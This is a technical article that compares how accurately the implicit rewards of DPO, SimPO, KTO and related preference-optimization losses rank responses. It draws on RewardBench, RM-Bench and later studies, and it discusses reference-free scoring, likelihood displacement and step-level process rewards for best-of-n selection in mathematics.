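The shape of the implicit reward matters even when training reaches the exact optimum. Huang and colleagues give an example with one prompt and four responses, two of them rare and, by chance, missing from the data. Of these two, the fitted reward gives the bad one 1 and the good one 0, the reverse of their true rewards. It correctly gives 0.5 to a common, mediocre response and 0 to the fourth. Suppose the reference model writes the mediocre response 50% of the time, each rare one 5% and the fourth 40%. With β = 0.1, the optimal DPO model writes the bad response 94% of the time, while the optimal χPO model writes it 26% of the time and the mediocre one 72%. The average true reward is 0.30 for the reference model, 0.03 for DPO and 0.36 for χPO. Both trained models contain the same mistaken reward and rank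 the four responses identically, but DPO gives far more probability to the top-ranked response.

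## Scoring with and without the reference model

Subtracting the reference model's log-probability is one of the two choices that can change how a reward ranks responses. Two benchmark papers tested this choice by scoring the same DPO models both ways, and every model had a lower overall accuracy without the reference. A simple identity shows what a reference-free score contains:

log π_θ(y|x) = log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + log π_ref(y|x).

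The first term on the right is the log-ratio, which measures what training changed. The second is the response's log-probability before training.

### Rankings that exist before training

Before preference training, the log-ratio is zero for every response, so any ranking it produces later must come from training. That ranking may not come from the preferences themselves, because training also has side effects on probabilities, such as likelihood displacement.

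A likelihood score, by contrast, ranks responses even before preference training. It favours fluent sentences and familiar phrases, and when summed over tokens it usually favours shorter responses. This ranking is partly useful, since a model trained on a lot of working code tends to give a buggy line a lower probability than the correct one. But a polished answer to the wrong question can also have a high probability.

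For a pair of responses, the log-likelihood gap is the log-ratio gap plus the gap under the reference model. In the two-answer example from the first section, the reference model's gap in favor of A was larger than B's gain from training, so A still had the higher log-likelihood.

The two scores can disagree in this way only when the reference gap has the opposite sign to the log-ratio gap and is larger in magnitude. On every such pair, the trained model's likelihood therefore gives the same order as the untrained model's. Dropping the reference from a DPO model's score either leaves the order of a pair unchanged or restores the order the model would have given before preference training.

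This holds if both scores are sums or both are averages per token. It can fail when one score is a summed log-ratio and the other is an average log-likelihood, because dividing by length can also change the order.

### The untrained model as a baseline

A reference-free accuracy of 62% means little without the accuracy of the untrained model on the same pairs. Training added only 2 points if the untrained model scored 60%, but 17 points if it scored 45%. The log-ratio doesn't need this extra measurement because its baseline is always 50%.

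The accuracies before and after training don't show how many pairs changed order. If training corrects 10% of the pairs and makes another 8% wrong, accuracy rises by 2 points, although the order of 18% of the pairs has changed. The most informative report would give the untrained accuracy and the number of pairs that changed in each direction.

Chen and colleagues came close to this in the study of likelihood rankings described in the first section. They separated out the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly, so they could tell that DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of them. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO's reward margins before and after training, but they used training pairs, so their comparison is not a baseline for held-out accuracy. The two benchmark comparisons below report no untrained baseline, although their results allow some inferences about it.

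### How RewardBench tests a score

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench from 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response that people had checked. The pairs fall into four sections:

| Section | Pairs | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Answer from a stronger model, or one with a higher rating | Answer from a weaker model, or one with a lower rating |
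| Chat Hard | 456 | Answer that follows the instruction | Often a well-written answer to a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refusal of a harmful request, or an answer to a harmless one | Harmful answer, or a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or a reference solution in mathematics | Code with a bug or a wrong solution |

The benchmark also has a fifth section, which contains about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets and counts half as much as each of the others in the overall score. In the Reasoning section, mathematics and code have equal weight, although code has more than twice as many pairs.

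In 2024, Lambert and colleagues scored a set of DPO models on the four main sections with and without their reference models. The last four columns of this table give the change in each section, in percentage points, when they removed the reference:

| Model | With reference | Without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
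| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

The full table has 14 models, although its caption mentions 10. Overall accuracy fell for all 14, by between 4.5 and 18 points. Safety and Chat Hard scores fell for every model. Reasoning scores rose for 11 and fell by at most 1.6 points for the other three.

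Tulu-2-DPO-13B averages 78.8 with the reference but scores 73.4 in the benchmark's main results, partly because the main results include the older datasets, on which DPO models do poorly. The rest of the difference seems to come from the comparison's use of an earlier round of scoring. Lambert and colleagues also published an older set of section scores for models with seven billion parameters. For all seven models that appear in both places, the plain mean of the four older section scores matches the average in the reference-free table. The comparison is therefore internally consistent, but its figures shouldn't be compared with those on the later leaderboard.

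The conference version of *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), published a year later, no longer discusses reference-free scoring in its main text. The evidence is best treated as an early result about models from 2023 and 2024.

### What the sections suggest about the baseline

Because the older section scores fit, one can add the reported changes to them and recover how each of the seven models scored without its reference. The models come from five families of base model (Mistral, Llama 2, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen), and their accuracies cover these ranges:

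| Section | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 54–98% | 81–89% |
| Chat Hard | 49–70% | 34–53% |
| Safety | 54–84% | 35–47% |
| Reasoning | 76–90% | 82–90% |

In every section but Chat Hard, the models' scores are much closer together without the reference model than with it. This suggests that the reference-free scores mostly reflect what language models have in common before preference training. Shared preference data could be another reason, since five of the seven models were trained on UltraFeedback, as Lambert and colleagues note. But shared data should make the log-ratios alike too, and even those five models have closer scores without the reference in those three sections. Scoring the same pairs with the models from before preference training would settle the question.

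The Safety scores are further below chance than random errors alone would put them. The preferred response is a refusal in 490 of the 740 pairs and an answer in the other 250. A score that always favoured answering over refusing would get 34% of the pairs right, and the seven models got between 35% and 47%. With the reference, Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO got 84%. Training had apparently made refusals more probable relative to harmful answers, but the harmful answers still had higher likelihoods.

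A similar explanation fits Chat Hard. Many of its rejected responses are fluent and resemble the preferred ones in style, but they answer a question about a related object or leave out part of the instruction.

Reasoning is different because the two answers in many of its pairs are nearly identical. Lambert and colleagues point out that in most of the code examples, only one or two tokens separate the correct version from the buggy one. The effects of length and style then cancel out almost completely, so the result depends on whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct token than to the faulty one. Models learn this from ordinary training on code, without any preference data.

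The log-ratio discards that knowledge. If the reference model gives the correct token a hundred times the probability of the bug, and preference training leaves that ratio unchanged, both versions have the same log-ratio. This would explain why Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO rose from 77% to 90% on Reasoning when Lambert and colleagues scored it without the reference model. Subtracting the reference therefore helps where the reference model's ranking is misleading, but hurts where that ranking is better than what preference training added.

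### Sum or average?

Lambert and colleagues mention that a reference-free score can be normalised in different ways, and that without normalisation it penalises long responses. They don't specify in their table's caption which version they used. The log-ratio in the comparison is a sum, so if the reference-free score was an average, the experiment both removed the reference model and divided by length, and some of the lost accuracy could come from the division.

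The Safety results suggest that the log-likelihood was averaged over tokens rather than summed. Refusals are usually short, while instructions for doing something harmful can run to hundreds of tokens, so a sum should favour the refusal in most pairs. A score that always favoured refusals would get 66% right, but the actual scores were far lower. An average removes the advantage of being short, so it could easily favour a long, predictable answer over a brief refusal. This evidence is indirect, and it depends on how long the responses in these pairs are.

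### Scoring against the wrong reference

Lambert and colleagues also tried scoring DPO models against a similar model that was not the one used in training. Accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. They report this in one sentence, without naming the models or giving figures, but the algebra makes it plausible. Call the other model π_alt:

log(π_θ/π_alt) = log(π_θ/π_ref) + log(π_ref/π_alt).

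The second term measures how two models differ for reasons unrelated to the preference data, and it can be large for a long response. Suppose training put the preferred response ahead by 3. If π_ref and π_alt differ by 0.1 per token on one response of 200 tokens and agree on the other, the second term adds a gap of 20, which could favor either response.

The models in the table still scored between 60% and 67% without a reference, which is better than they did with the wrong one. This is probably because two similar models assign probability to text for mostly the same reasons. Subtracting one from the other cancels the useful information they share, such as which line of code has a bug, and leaves mainly their idiosyncrasies. Without a reference, that information stays in the score, along with the misleading part.

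Anyone who scores a downloaded model therefore needs to know which model its developers started from, and developers do not always publish this. Lambert and colleagues give the example of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models, which are documented only as "trained with DPO". The Qwen models are also the only ones in the table that did better on Chat without a reference, by 25 to 36 points. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 54% on these easy pairs with the reference and 89% without it. An incorrect reference could produce this pattern, but Qwen's good results with the reference on Chat Hard and Reasoning count against this.

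### RM-Bench's comparison

The easy pairs in RewardBench often compare a strong model's response with a weak model's, so a score can rank them correctly by tracking the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this shortcut in *RM-Bench*. For most of the roughly 1,300 prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a correct response and one with an error. The exception is harmful requests, for which a model without safety training wrote the rejected response.

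Each response has a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Comparing every version of the preferred response with every version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three, the preferred response has the more elaborate style in three, and the rejected response has it in the other three.

Liu and colleagues took DPO models from the Tulu 2.5 series, trained on four preference datasets, and scored them with and without Tulu-2-13B as the reference. They also tested conventional reward models, trained as classifiers on the same four datasets:

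| Average accuracy | HH-RLHF | StackExchange | Nectar | Chatbot Arena 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with reference | 62.1% | 59.9% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Classifier | 60.1% | 56.9% | 54.1% | 52.2% |
| DPO without reference | 54.4% | 53.6% | 44.6% | 47.8% |

Removing the reference model lowered accuracy by 6.3 to 14.2 points, which moved the DPO models from first place to last on every dataset. Liu and colleagues set the missing reference probability to 1, which leaves the summed log-probability under the trained model. Both scores are then sums, so when they disagree on a pair, the reference-free score ranks it the same way as the reference model, Tulu-2-13B. Since accuracy fell, Tulu-2-13B must have ranked more of those pairs wrongly than correctly.

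The four models all started from Tulu-2-13B, so the differences between their reference-free scores must come from training. Those scores span 9.8 points, so whatever Tulu-2-13B itself would have scored, at least one of the four must differ from it by 4.9 points or more. Preference training therefore changed the likelihood rankings to some extent, though the narrow ranges in RewardBench might suggest otherwise.

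The benchmark's design also pulls the accuracy of a summed log-likelihood towards 50%. In the chat section, concise responses average 40 tokens and detailed ones at least 350. If the shorter response always won, the score would be wrong on all three comparisons where the preferred response is more elaborate and right on all three where it is less elaborate. Even with 60% accuracy on matching styles, the average would be only 53%. But length is probably not the whole explanation. Under the same assumption, the Nectar model's 44.6% would require an accuracy of 34% on matching styles. Lengths also differ less in the mathematics and code sections, so the shorter response should win less reliably there. An average log-likelihood, which Liu and colleagues did not report for these models, would be a fairer test of scoring without a reference.

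A score can still depend on style after subtracting the reference. With its reference, Tulu-2-DPO-13B got 86.9% of the comparisons right when the preferred response had the more elaborate style and 37.7% when the rejected one did. The log-ratio removes the length effect that existed before training, but it keeps any bias toward long, formatted answers that the model learned from the preference data.

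Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model is also why the DPO models beat the classifiers. The drop in accuracy without the reference model is weak evidence for this. It shows that a DPO model's score needs the reference model, but the classifiers never used one, so the experiment doesn't show why they did worse.

### Models trained to be scored without a reference

These results are not direct evidence against SimPO or ORPO, because both benchmark papers removed the reference from models that had been trained with one. DPO's loss falls when a model improves on the reference's ranking, even if the preferred response remains less probable than the rejected one, while SimPO's loss stays high until the preferred response is more probable.

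For example, a preferred and a rejected response of 100 tokens each might have average log-likelihoods of −1.0 and −0.6 before training. If training moves each by 0.1 in the right direction, to −0.9 and −0.7, the log-ratio gap becomes 20. With β = 0.1, DPO's reward margin is then 2, its loss is 0.13, and the pair's gradient weight has fallen to 12% of its maximum. But the rejected response still has the higher average log-likelihood, so SimPO's loss, with β = 2.5 and γ = 1.4, would be 2.04, and its gradient weight would be 87% of the maximum. SimPO would therefore train the model much more strongly than DPO to correct this ranking.

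The reverse test would score a SimPO or ORPO model against its starting model. RewardBench and RM-Bench make this comparison only for DPO models, so they don't show how this test would turn out, but the same reasoning suggests that the log-ratio would be at a disadvantage. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred response an average log-likelihood of −0.5 and the rejected one −2.5. The pair already satisfies SimPO's margin, and its weight in the gradient is only 3% of the maximum. If training on other pairs lowers the preferred response to −0.6 and leaves the rejected one unchanged, SimPO's score still ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The log-ratio ranks it wrongly, because the preferred response has lost probability and the rejected one has not.

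If the log-ratio nevertheless did better than the average log-likelihood on held-out pairs, the starting model's ranking would be lowering the accuracy of SimPO's score. If it did worse, part of that accuracy would come from knowledge the model had before preference training. That would be fine for a score used only to rank responses, but it would make the accuracy a poor measure of what the model had learned from the preferences.

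For ORPO, the result would also depend on the choice of starting model. ORPO combines imitation and preference training in a single stage, so a log-ratio against the model from before that stage would mix their effects, and there is no intermediate model for separating them.

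## Accuracy on held-out preference pairs, loss by loss

In 2024, Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO's reward ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's. If this held generally, a reward could omit the reference model as long as training had not used one. A broader test in 2026 had mixed results. There is one matched comparison of KTO with DPO, and there seem to be none for IPO or ORPO.

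### DPO and SimPO

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (ICML 2026) reports the broader test. It covers three models, each trained for one pass over UltraFeedback. The held-out pairs come from UltraFeedback and from two datasets not used in training, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues and HelpSteer2.

The table below gives reward accuracy in percent. N-DPO is length-normalised DPO with a penalty on changes in a pair's combined probability. DPO+SFT adds a supervised term for the preferred response, and DPOP adds a penalty for making that response less probable than it is under the reference model.

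| Model and test set | DPO | SimPO | N-DPO | DPO+SFT | DPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 80.7 | 82.1 | – | 53.2 | 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B, HH-RLHF | 55.1 | 57.2 | – | 51.0 | 56.7 |
| Mistral-7B, HelpSteer2 | 66.2 | 64.3 | – | 59.1 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 74.7 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 37.7 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HH-RLHF | 59.6 | 57.0 | 58.7 | 46.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer2 | 68.2 | 67.2 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 55.2 |
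| OLMo-7B, UltraFeedback | 71.1 | 60.2 | 73.3 | 59.1 | 67.0 |
| OLMo-7B, HH-RLHF | 53.3 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 51.9 | 54.9 |
| OLMo-7B, HelpSteer2 | 64.1 | 53.7 | 64.3 | 66.2 | 56.0 |

The published values for N-DPO on Mistral are unusable. The first, 94.28, is also that model's AlpacaEval score, so the row seems to be shifted by one column.

DPO is ahead of SimPO in five of the nine comparisons and behind in four. SimPO also leads on UltraFeedback with Mistral and Llama, but only by about 1.5 points. On HelpSteer2, DPO leads with all three models.

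Both of the large gaps are on OLMo, and they probably reflect a SimPO run that barely trained the model. The hyperparameter search selected the smallest learning rate, β and margin tested, and the paper reports difficulty applying SimPO to this model. SimPO raised OLMo's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 4.5% to only 5.2%, while DPO raised it to 9.0%. Without OLMo, each method wins three of the six comparisons.

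Most of the remaining gaps are too small to interpret. Every usable HelpSteer2 value is a multiple of 1/384, which suggests a test set of 384 pairs. An accuracy near 65% would then have a standard error of 2.4 points, larger than DPO's leads of 1.8 points on Mistral and 1.0 on Llama. Another table in the paper reports some of the reward accuracies again, apparently for the same settings, but with values that differ from the main results by up to 2.8 points. The paper gives standard errors for its win rates and benchmark scores but not for reward accuracy, and it does not mention repeating any training run with a different random seed.

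On HH-RLHF, no model gets above 60%, partly because the labels are noisy. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for older preference datasets of this kind at 60% to 70%, because annotators disagree with each other. Suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong at random. A reward that ranks 74% of the pairs correctly would then agree with 59.6% of the labels (0.74 × 0.7 + 0.26 × 0.3), which is DPO's figure for Llama. SimPO's 57.0% would correspond to ranking about 68% of the pairs correctly. With this much noise, the measured difference in accuracy between two rewards is only 40% of the true difference, so a measured gap of 2.5 points could mean a true gap of about 6.

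### Which score did the test use?

The paper describes its score only as a "length-normalized reward" and does not say whether the score subtracts the reference model's log-probability. The natural reading is that the paper scored each model with its own formula, an average log-ratio for DPO and an average log-likelihood for SimPO. But when it examines individual tokens, it uses the change from the reference model for SimPO too, to make the methods comparable. If the accuracy test did the same, it compared two training losses under one scoring formula and did not test SimPO's own reward.

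Dividing by length also puts DPO at a disadvantage, because its loss compares sums while SimPO and N-DPO compare averages during training. DPO might have done better here with the summed log-ratio.

Another problem is that the researchers picked each method's settings for the best win rate on AlpacaEval 1, which is based on the model's own answers. Settings that are best for chat can be poor for ranking, as Meng and colleagues found when they varied γ, and the drop in ranking accuracy may differ between losses. The table is therefore a fair guide to how accurate the rewards are when each method is tuned for chat, but a weaker guide to which loss could produce the more accurate reward if tuned for accuracy.

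The evidence shows no clear difference between the losses on the two models where both trained properly. That counts against the 2024 claim as a general rule, but it doesn't show that the original measurement was wrong.

### Likelihood displacement

Likelihood displacement, the fall in the probability of preferred responses during training, can occur with both DPO and SimPO. The lost probability has to go to other text. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* illustrates this with three responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only training pair prefers B to A. Suppose that training leaves the model at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With β = 1, the rewards are:

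| | Reference | After training | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rejected) | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 |
| B (preferred) | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.41 |
| C (never compared) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The reward ranks the training pair correctly, even though B has become less probable. It also scores C highest, though the raters expressed no opinion about C.

Whether this lowers held-out accuracy depends on the test pairs. If both responses resemble the training data, their probabilities tend to fall together, and the shared drop cancels in the reward margin. Errors are more likely on pairs that compare a familiar kind of response with an unfamiliar one, such as B against C. Held-out pairs from the training dataset should contain few of these, so a model could score well on them and still assign too high a reward to text unlike anything the raters saw.

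The fall in probability is very uneven across tokens. After DPO training on Llama, the log-probability of the token that fell most in a response had typically dropped by about 10, while most tokens had changed by less than 2.5. In the paper's sample for Mistral, the 4.9% of tokens with the largest drops account for about two thirds of the net fall. Many of them are full stops, line breaks, commas and words such as "the" and "and", and about half are fragments of words. A single drop of 10 changes a summed log-ratio as much as a drop of 0.05 on each of 200 tokens. A few tokens that have little to do with quality may therefore cause some of the errors on held-out pairs, although the paper does not test this.

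On Llama, N-DPO's penalty kept the likelihood of the preferred responses roughly constant throughout training. The token statistics for the other two models are less favourable. On Mistral, the average change per token was −0.48 with N-DPO and −0.30 with DPO. On OLMo, it was −0.38 with N-DPO and −0.16 with DPO. N-DPO's learning rates were about three times as high as DPO's, which may explain the larger falls.

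Yet N-DPO ranked pairs more accurately than DPO in five of the six usable comparisons, including all three on OLMo, where the average fall was larger. Its clearest gain was 6.8 points on HelpSteer2 with Llama. The paper tests length-normalised DPO without the penalty only on chat win rates, so these gains could come from the penalty, the division by length, or a test score that matches N-DPO's loss better than it matches DPO's.

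A larger reward margin on a training chart is poor evidence of a more accurate reward. Raising the penalty's strength from 0.025 to 0.1 reduced the margins in every case. For N-SimPO on Llama, the average margin fell from 6.1 to 5.4 while accuracy rose from 78.6% to 79.3%. At the weakest penalty, N-SimPO's margin on Llama was nearly twice N-DPO's, but its accuracy was half a percentage point lower.

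### Losses that hold up the preferred response

DPO+SFT and DPOP mostly have the worst accuracy, and together they fall below plain DPO in 15 of 18 comparisons. Both act directly to keep the preferred response probable, so they should have the best accuracy if displacement damaged the reward.

The most striking result is DPO+SFT's 37.7% accuracy for Llama on UltraFeedback, which is far below chance even though the model was trained on the same kind of data. The run seems to have failed, since the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 25.1% before training to 4.1% after. The paper also reports two AlpacaEval 1 scores for DPO+SFT on Llama, 76.4% and 93.5%, so the name may refer to two different models.

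The pattern holds without that model. On UltraFeedback, DPO+SFT is 27.5 points below DPO for Mistral and 12.0 points below it for OLMo, and DPOP is 4 to 13 points below DPO for all three models. On HH-RLHF, DPOP matches or slightly beats DPO, but the labels in that dataset limit how much any method can outperform the others.

One likely cause is that the extra terms give training another way to lower the loss. A supervised term can make rejected responses more probable along with the preferred ones, as in Hong and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment. The log-ratio then partly measures a general resemblance to the training answers, which both responses in a pair share. DPOP's penalty can have a similar effect, since the model can reduce it by making the preferred response more probable without widening the gap. Choosing settings by chat win rate may also have hurt these two losses more than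 the others.

Keeping the likelihood of the preferred response from falling does help preserve a model's general abilities. Across seven tests of common sense and general knowledge, DPO lowered the average score of all three models by 1.6 to 3.3 points, while DPOP raised it by 0.8 to 1.4. That is a good reason to restrain displacement, but on this evidence there is much less reason to do so for the sake of an accurate reward.

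### KTO and DPO

For KTO, the best comparison comes from RewardBench's 2024 results. Contextual AI's Archangel series includes seven language models that each exist in a KTO version and a DPO version, both following supervised fine-tuning. Lambert and colleagues scored all of them by the log-ratio, so only the training differs. The last column leaves out the Reasoning section and keeps the weights of the others:

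| Base model | KTO | DPO | Difference | Difference without Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 54.0 | 51.0 | +3.0 | +1.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 54.0 | 51.9 | +2.1 | −0.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 54.4 | 51.3 | +3.1 | +2.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 49.9 | 49.7 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama 7B | 52.1 | 51.9 | +0.2 | −3.3 |
| Llama 13B | 57.9 | 52.8 | +5.1 | −1.1 |
| Llama 30B | 58.9 | 57.3 | +1.6 | +1.2 |

KTO scores higher in all seven model pairs. If the two losses were equally good and the pairs independent, one or the other would win all seven about once in 64 tries. But the models belong to one series, so a quirk in the training recipe could favor the same loss in every pair. Given the number of test pairs in RewardBench, each overall score has a standard error of about one point, so the two gaps of 0.2 are meaningless on their own.

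KTO beats DPO overall in all seven pairs only because of the Reasoning section, where it leads in six. With Llama 13B, KTO scores 70.8% on Reasoning and DPO scores 44.0%, which accounts for more than the whole overall gap between them. Without Reasoning, KTO wins four of the seven pairs. DPO does better on Safety in four pairs, by 7.5 to 11.8 points. KTO leads on the older preference datasets in every pair, but never by more than 2.1 points.

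Length may also matter. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench so that preferred responses are about as long as rejected ones or shorter, so a reward that favours long answers scores lower. If the Archangel models trained with DPO favour length more than those trained with KTO, some of KTO's lead would come from the benchmark's design. Lambert and colleagues note that a full account of length would need more detailed statistical tests.

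More fundamentally, all fourteen rewards are weak. None scores above 59, where random guessing gets 50, and all score below 50 on Chat Hard. A small, consistent lead among rewards this weak might not hold among better ones.

The low scores are not due to KTO itself. Eurus-7B-KTO, from other developers, reached 68.3 on the same benchmark, between two DPO models of similar size, OLMo-7B-Instruct at 66.7 and Tulu-2-DPO-7B at 71.7. The results include no DPO version of Eurus, so its score doesn't help decide which loss is better. But it suggests that the base model and the data matter more than the choice between KTO and DPO, since Eurus is 9.4 points ahead of the best Archangel model and the largest gap within an Archangel pair is 5.1.

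### IPO and ORPO

No published comparison of held-out reward accuracy appears to include IPO or ORPO. RewardBench's full table has no model labelled as trained with either loss. Comparisons that do include them evaluate the models' responses. In Meng and colleagues' tests on AlpacaEval 2, ORPO had a higher length-adjusted win rate than IPO with both Mistral models and a lower one with both Llama 3 models.

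In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) compared ORPO with DPO, KTO and reinforcement learning on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. ORPO's safety training carried over worst to new prompts. On one unfamiliar set of harmful requests, the ORPO model gave unsafe answers to 50%, the KTO model to 37% and the DPO model to 3%. They suggest that ORPO's supervised term may be responsible.

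Results like these don't reliably indicate reward accuracy. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, the OLMo model trained with DPO+SFT had the highest accuracy of any OLMo model on HelpSteer2 but the lowest length-adjusted win rate, 2.7%, which was below the untrained model's 4.5%.

According to the derivations, IPO and DPO order responses identically at their optima, so a large difference in accuracy would have to come from limited data or from how training proceeds. Noisy labels could favour either loss, because under IPO a mislabelled pair has no gradient at the target margin but a larger gradient than under DPO when it is far from that target.

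The poor accuracy of DPO+SFT suggests that ORPO may also be inaccurate, since ORPO's supervised term dominates at the usual settings. But the two methods differ in their preference terms and in their scores. Measuring ORPO's accuracy directly would require only a trained model and a set of held-out pairs.

### How far behind explicit reward models?

DPO's reward also tends to be less accurate than an explicit reward model's. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that DPO's reward can fit its training data, but in five settings where the test data differed from the training data, its accuracy was on average 3% lower than an explicit model's, and up to 7% lower. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether rewards adapt to the style that a prompt calls for. Tulu-3-8B-DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with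 62.7% for an explicit reward model with the same backbone.

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to the implicit reward's reliance on surface cues. A log-ratio adds up changes in the probabilities of particular tokens, whereas an explicit reward model scores an internal representation of the text. If the training pairs prefer "Yes" to "No", and a test pair offers "Certainly" and "Never", an explicit model can score "Certainly" highly if its representation is close to that of "Yes". Training has raised the probability of the token "Yes", but it may have left that of "Certainly" unchanged, or even lowered it, since the probabilities must sum to one. This fits the weakness they measured on paraphrases and translations. SimPO and ORPO also build their scores from the probabilities of particular tokens, so one would expect them to share the weakness even though they drop the reference model.

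## Using the rewards outside training

Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward ranks two responses chosen in advance. In practice, people may also use a reward to pick the best of 64 answers or to decide which training pairs to discard. The log-ratio has worked for both tasks in the few settings where researchers have tried it. The size of the log-ratio is a much less reliable measure of how well the trained model writes.

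### Scores for single steps

A reward for a whole mathematical solution doesn't show where the solution went wrong. A process reward model scores each step instead, but training one normally requires a label for every step. The usual automatic method completes the solution several times from each step and counts how often the final answer is correct. With ten steps and eight completions per step, this requires generating 80 completions for each problem.

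Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, argue that a log-ratio reward already contains step scores. Since the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, stopping it after step t gives a running total:

q_t = β log(π_θ(first t steps)/π_ref(first t steps)).

The score of step t is q_t − q_(t−1), which is the part of the log-ratio that comes from that step's own tokens. The running total has a further property:

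q_t = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)],

where r is the log-ratio reward of the finished response, and the average runs over the ways in which the reference model might complete the first t steps. To see why, note that exp(r(y)/β) is just π_θ(y)/π_ref(y). This ratio is the ratio for the first t steps times the ratio for the rest. Averaging the second factor multiplies each completion's ratio by its reference probability, which leaves its probability under π_θ. Those probabilities add up to one, so only the ratio for the first t steps remains.

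Suppose a solution has two steps and β is 1. The reference model writes a sound or a flawed first step equally often. It then reaches the correct answer 60% of the time after a sound step and 10% of the time after a flawed one. Training triples the weight of every correct solution relative to the wrong ones. The scores are then:

| Solution | First step | Second step | Sum | Lowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
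| Sound step, correct answer | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Sound step, wrong answer | 0.26 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.79 |
| Flawed step, correct answer | −0.35 | 0.92 | 0.57 | −0.35 |
| Flawed step, wrong answer | −0.35 | −0.18 | −0.53 | −0.35 |

The sound first step gets the higher score, although the training signal concerned only final answers.

Yuan and colleagues call the running total an exact expectation of the reward, but it is an exponential average, which gives extra weight to the best completions and so lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. They argue that this is an advantage because calling a step good if any completion succeeds is too generous, while counting the share of successes is too harsh when the model is weak. A value in between could well be more accurate than either, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

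The identity also holds for any two language models, provided that the reference can produce everything the trained model can. It therefore shows only that the step scores are consistent with the reward for the whole response, not that this reward is good.

### Best-of-n in mathematics

To find out, Yuan and colleagues took 33,000 mathematics problems, sampled eight solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and checked the final answers. They trained the same model on the results with four losses (DPO, KTO, NCA and cross-entropy), all using the log-ratio. The cross-entropy loss is an ordinary classifier loss on the log-ratio, like BCO's without the shift.

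They then used each trained model to select from 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by three other models, on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Each solution was scored by its lowest-scoring step rather than by the summed log-ratio. In the example above, the sum is the same for the two correct solutions, while the lowest-step score is higher for the one with sound reasoning. But the lowest-step score is the same for the two solutions that begin with a flaw.

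The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions over the nine combinations, next to the accuracy of each trained model when it solved the problems itself:

| Training loss | Best-of-n accuracy | Accuracy as a solver |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| NCA | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| KTO | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| None (likelihood of the starting model) | 45.8% | 45.2% |

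Picking a solution at random would give 39.1%, so every score was useful. Each of the nine accuracies has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap between DPO and NCA is hard to interpret. KTO's deficit is harder to dismiss, since KTO did no better than the likelihood under a model not trained on these data.

Yuan and colleagues treat the loss as secondary to the formula because their derivation uses only the log-ratio and works whatever loss produced the model. That is a good reason to expect step scores from all four losses, but the scores need not be equally good. On the same problems, DPO beat KTO by 4.7 points and the paper's own version of Math-Shepherd, an established method that uses step labels, by 2.6. KTO lost to Math-Shepherd and only tied with AutoPSV, another method for labelling steps, although the paper's introduction describes all four variants as better than the baselines.

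Some of the spread may come from the data. DPO and NCA used pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, while KTO and cross-entropy used all the solutions, unpaired. Balancing correct and incorrect solutions within each problem raised the cross-entropy result from 48.4% to 49.0%.

A direct test of the formula would need an explicit reward model trained on the same final answers. The three explicit outcome models in the comparison averaged between 46.6% and 46.9%, but their developers trained them on other data. The closest to a direct test is the later comparison by Razin and colleagues, in which the log-ratio did about as well as explicit reward models in mathematics and code but usually not elsewhere. Success in mathematics is therefore expected, and it is weak evidence that the log-ratio would succeed in ordinary conversation.

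Collecting data for Math-Shepherd and training it took about 38.8 times as much computation as the method's cross-entropy version. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't help the DPO model, whose average over the nine combinations fell from 50.4% to 50.1%. Yuan and colleagues caution that noisy labels or a poor training method could explain this.

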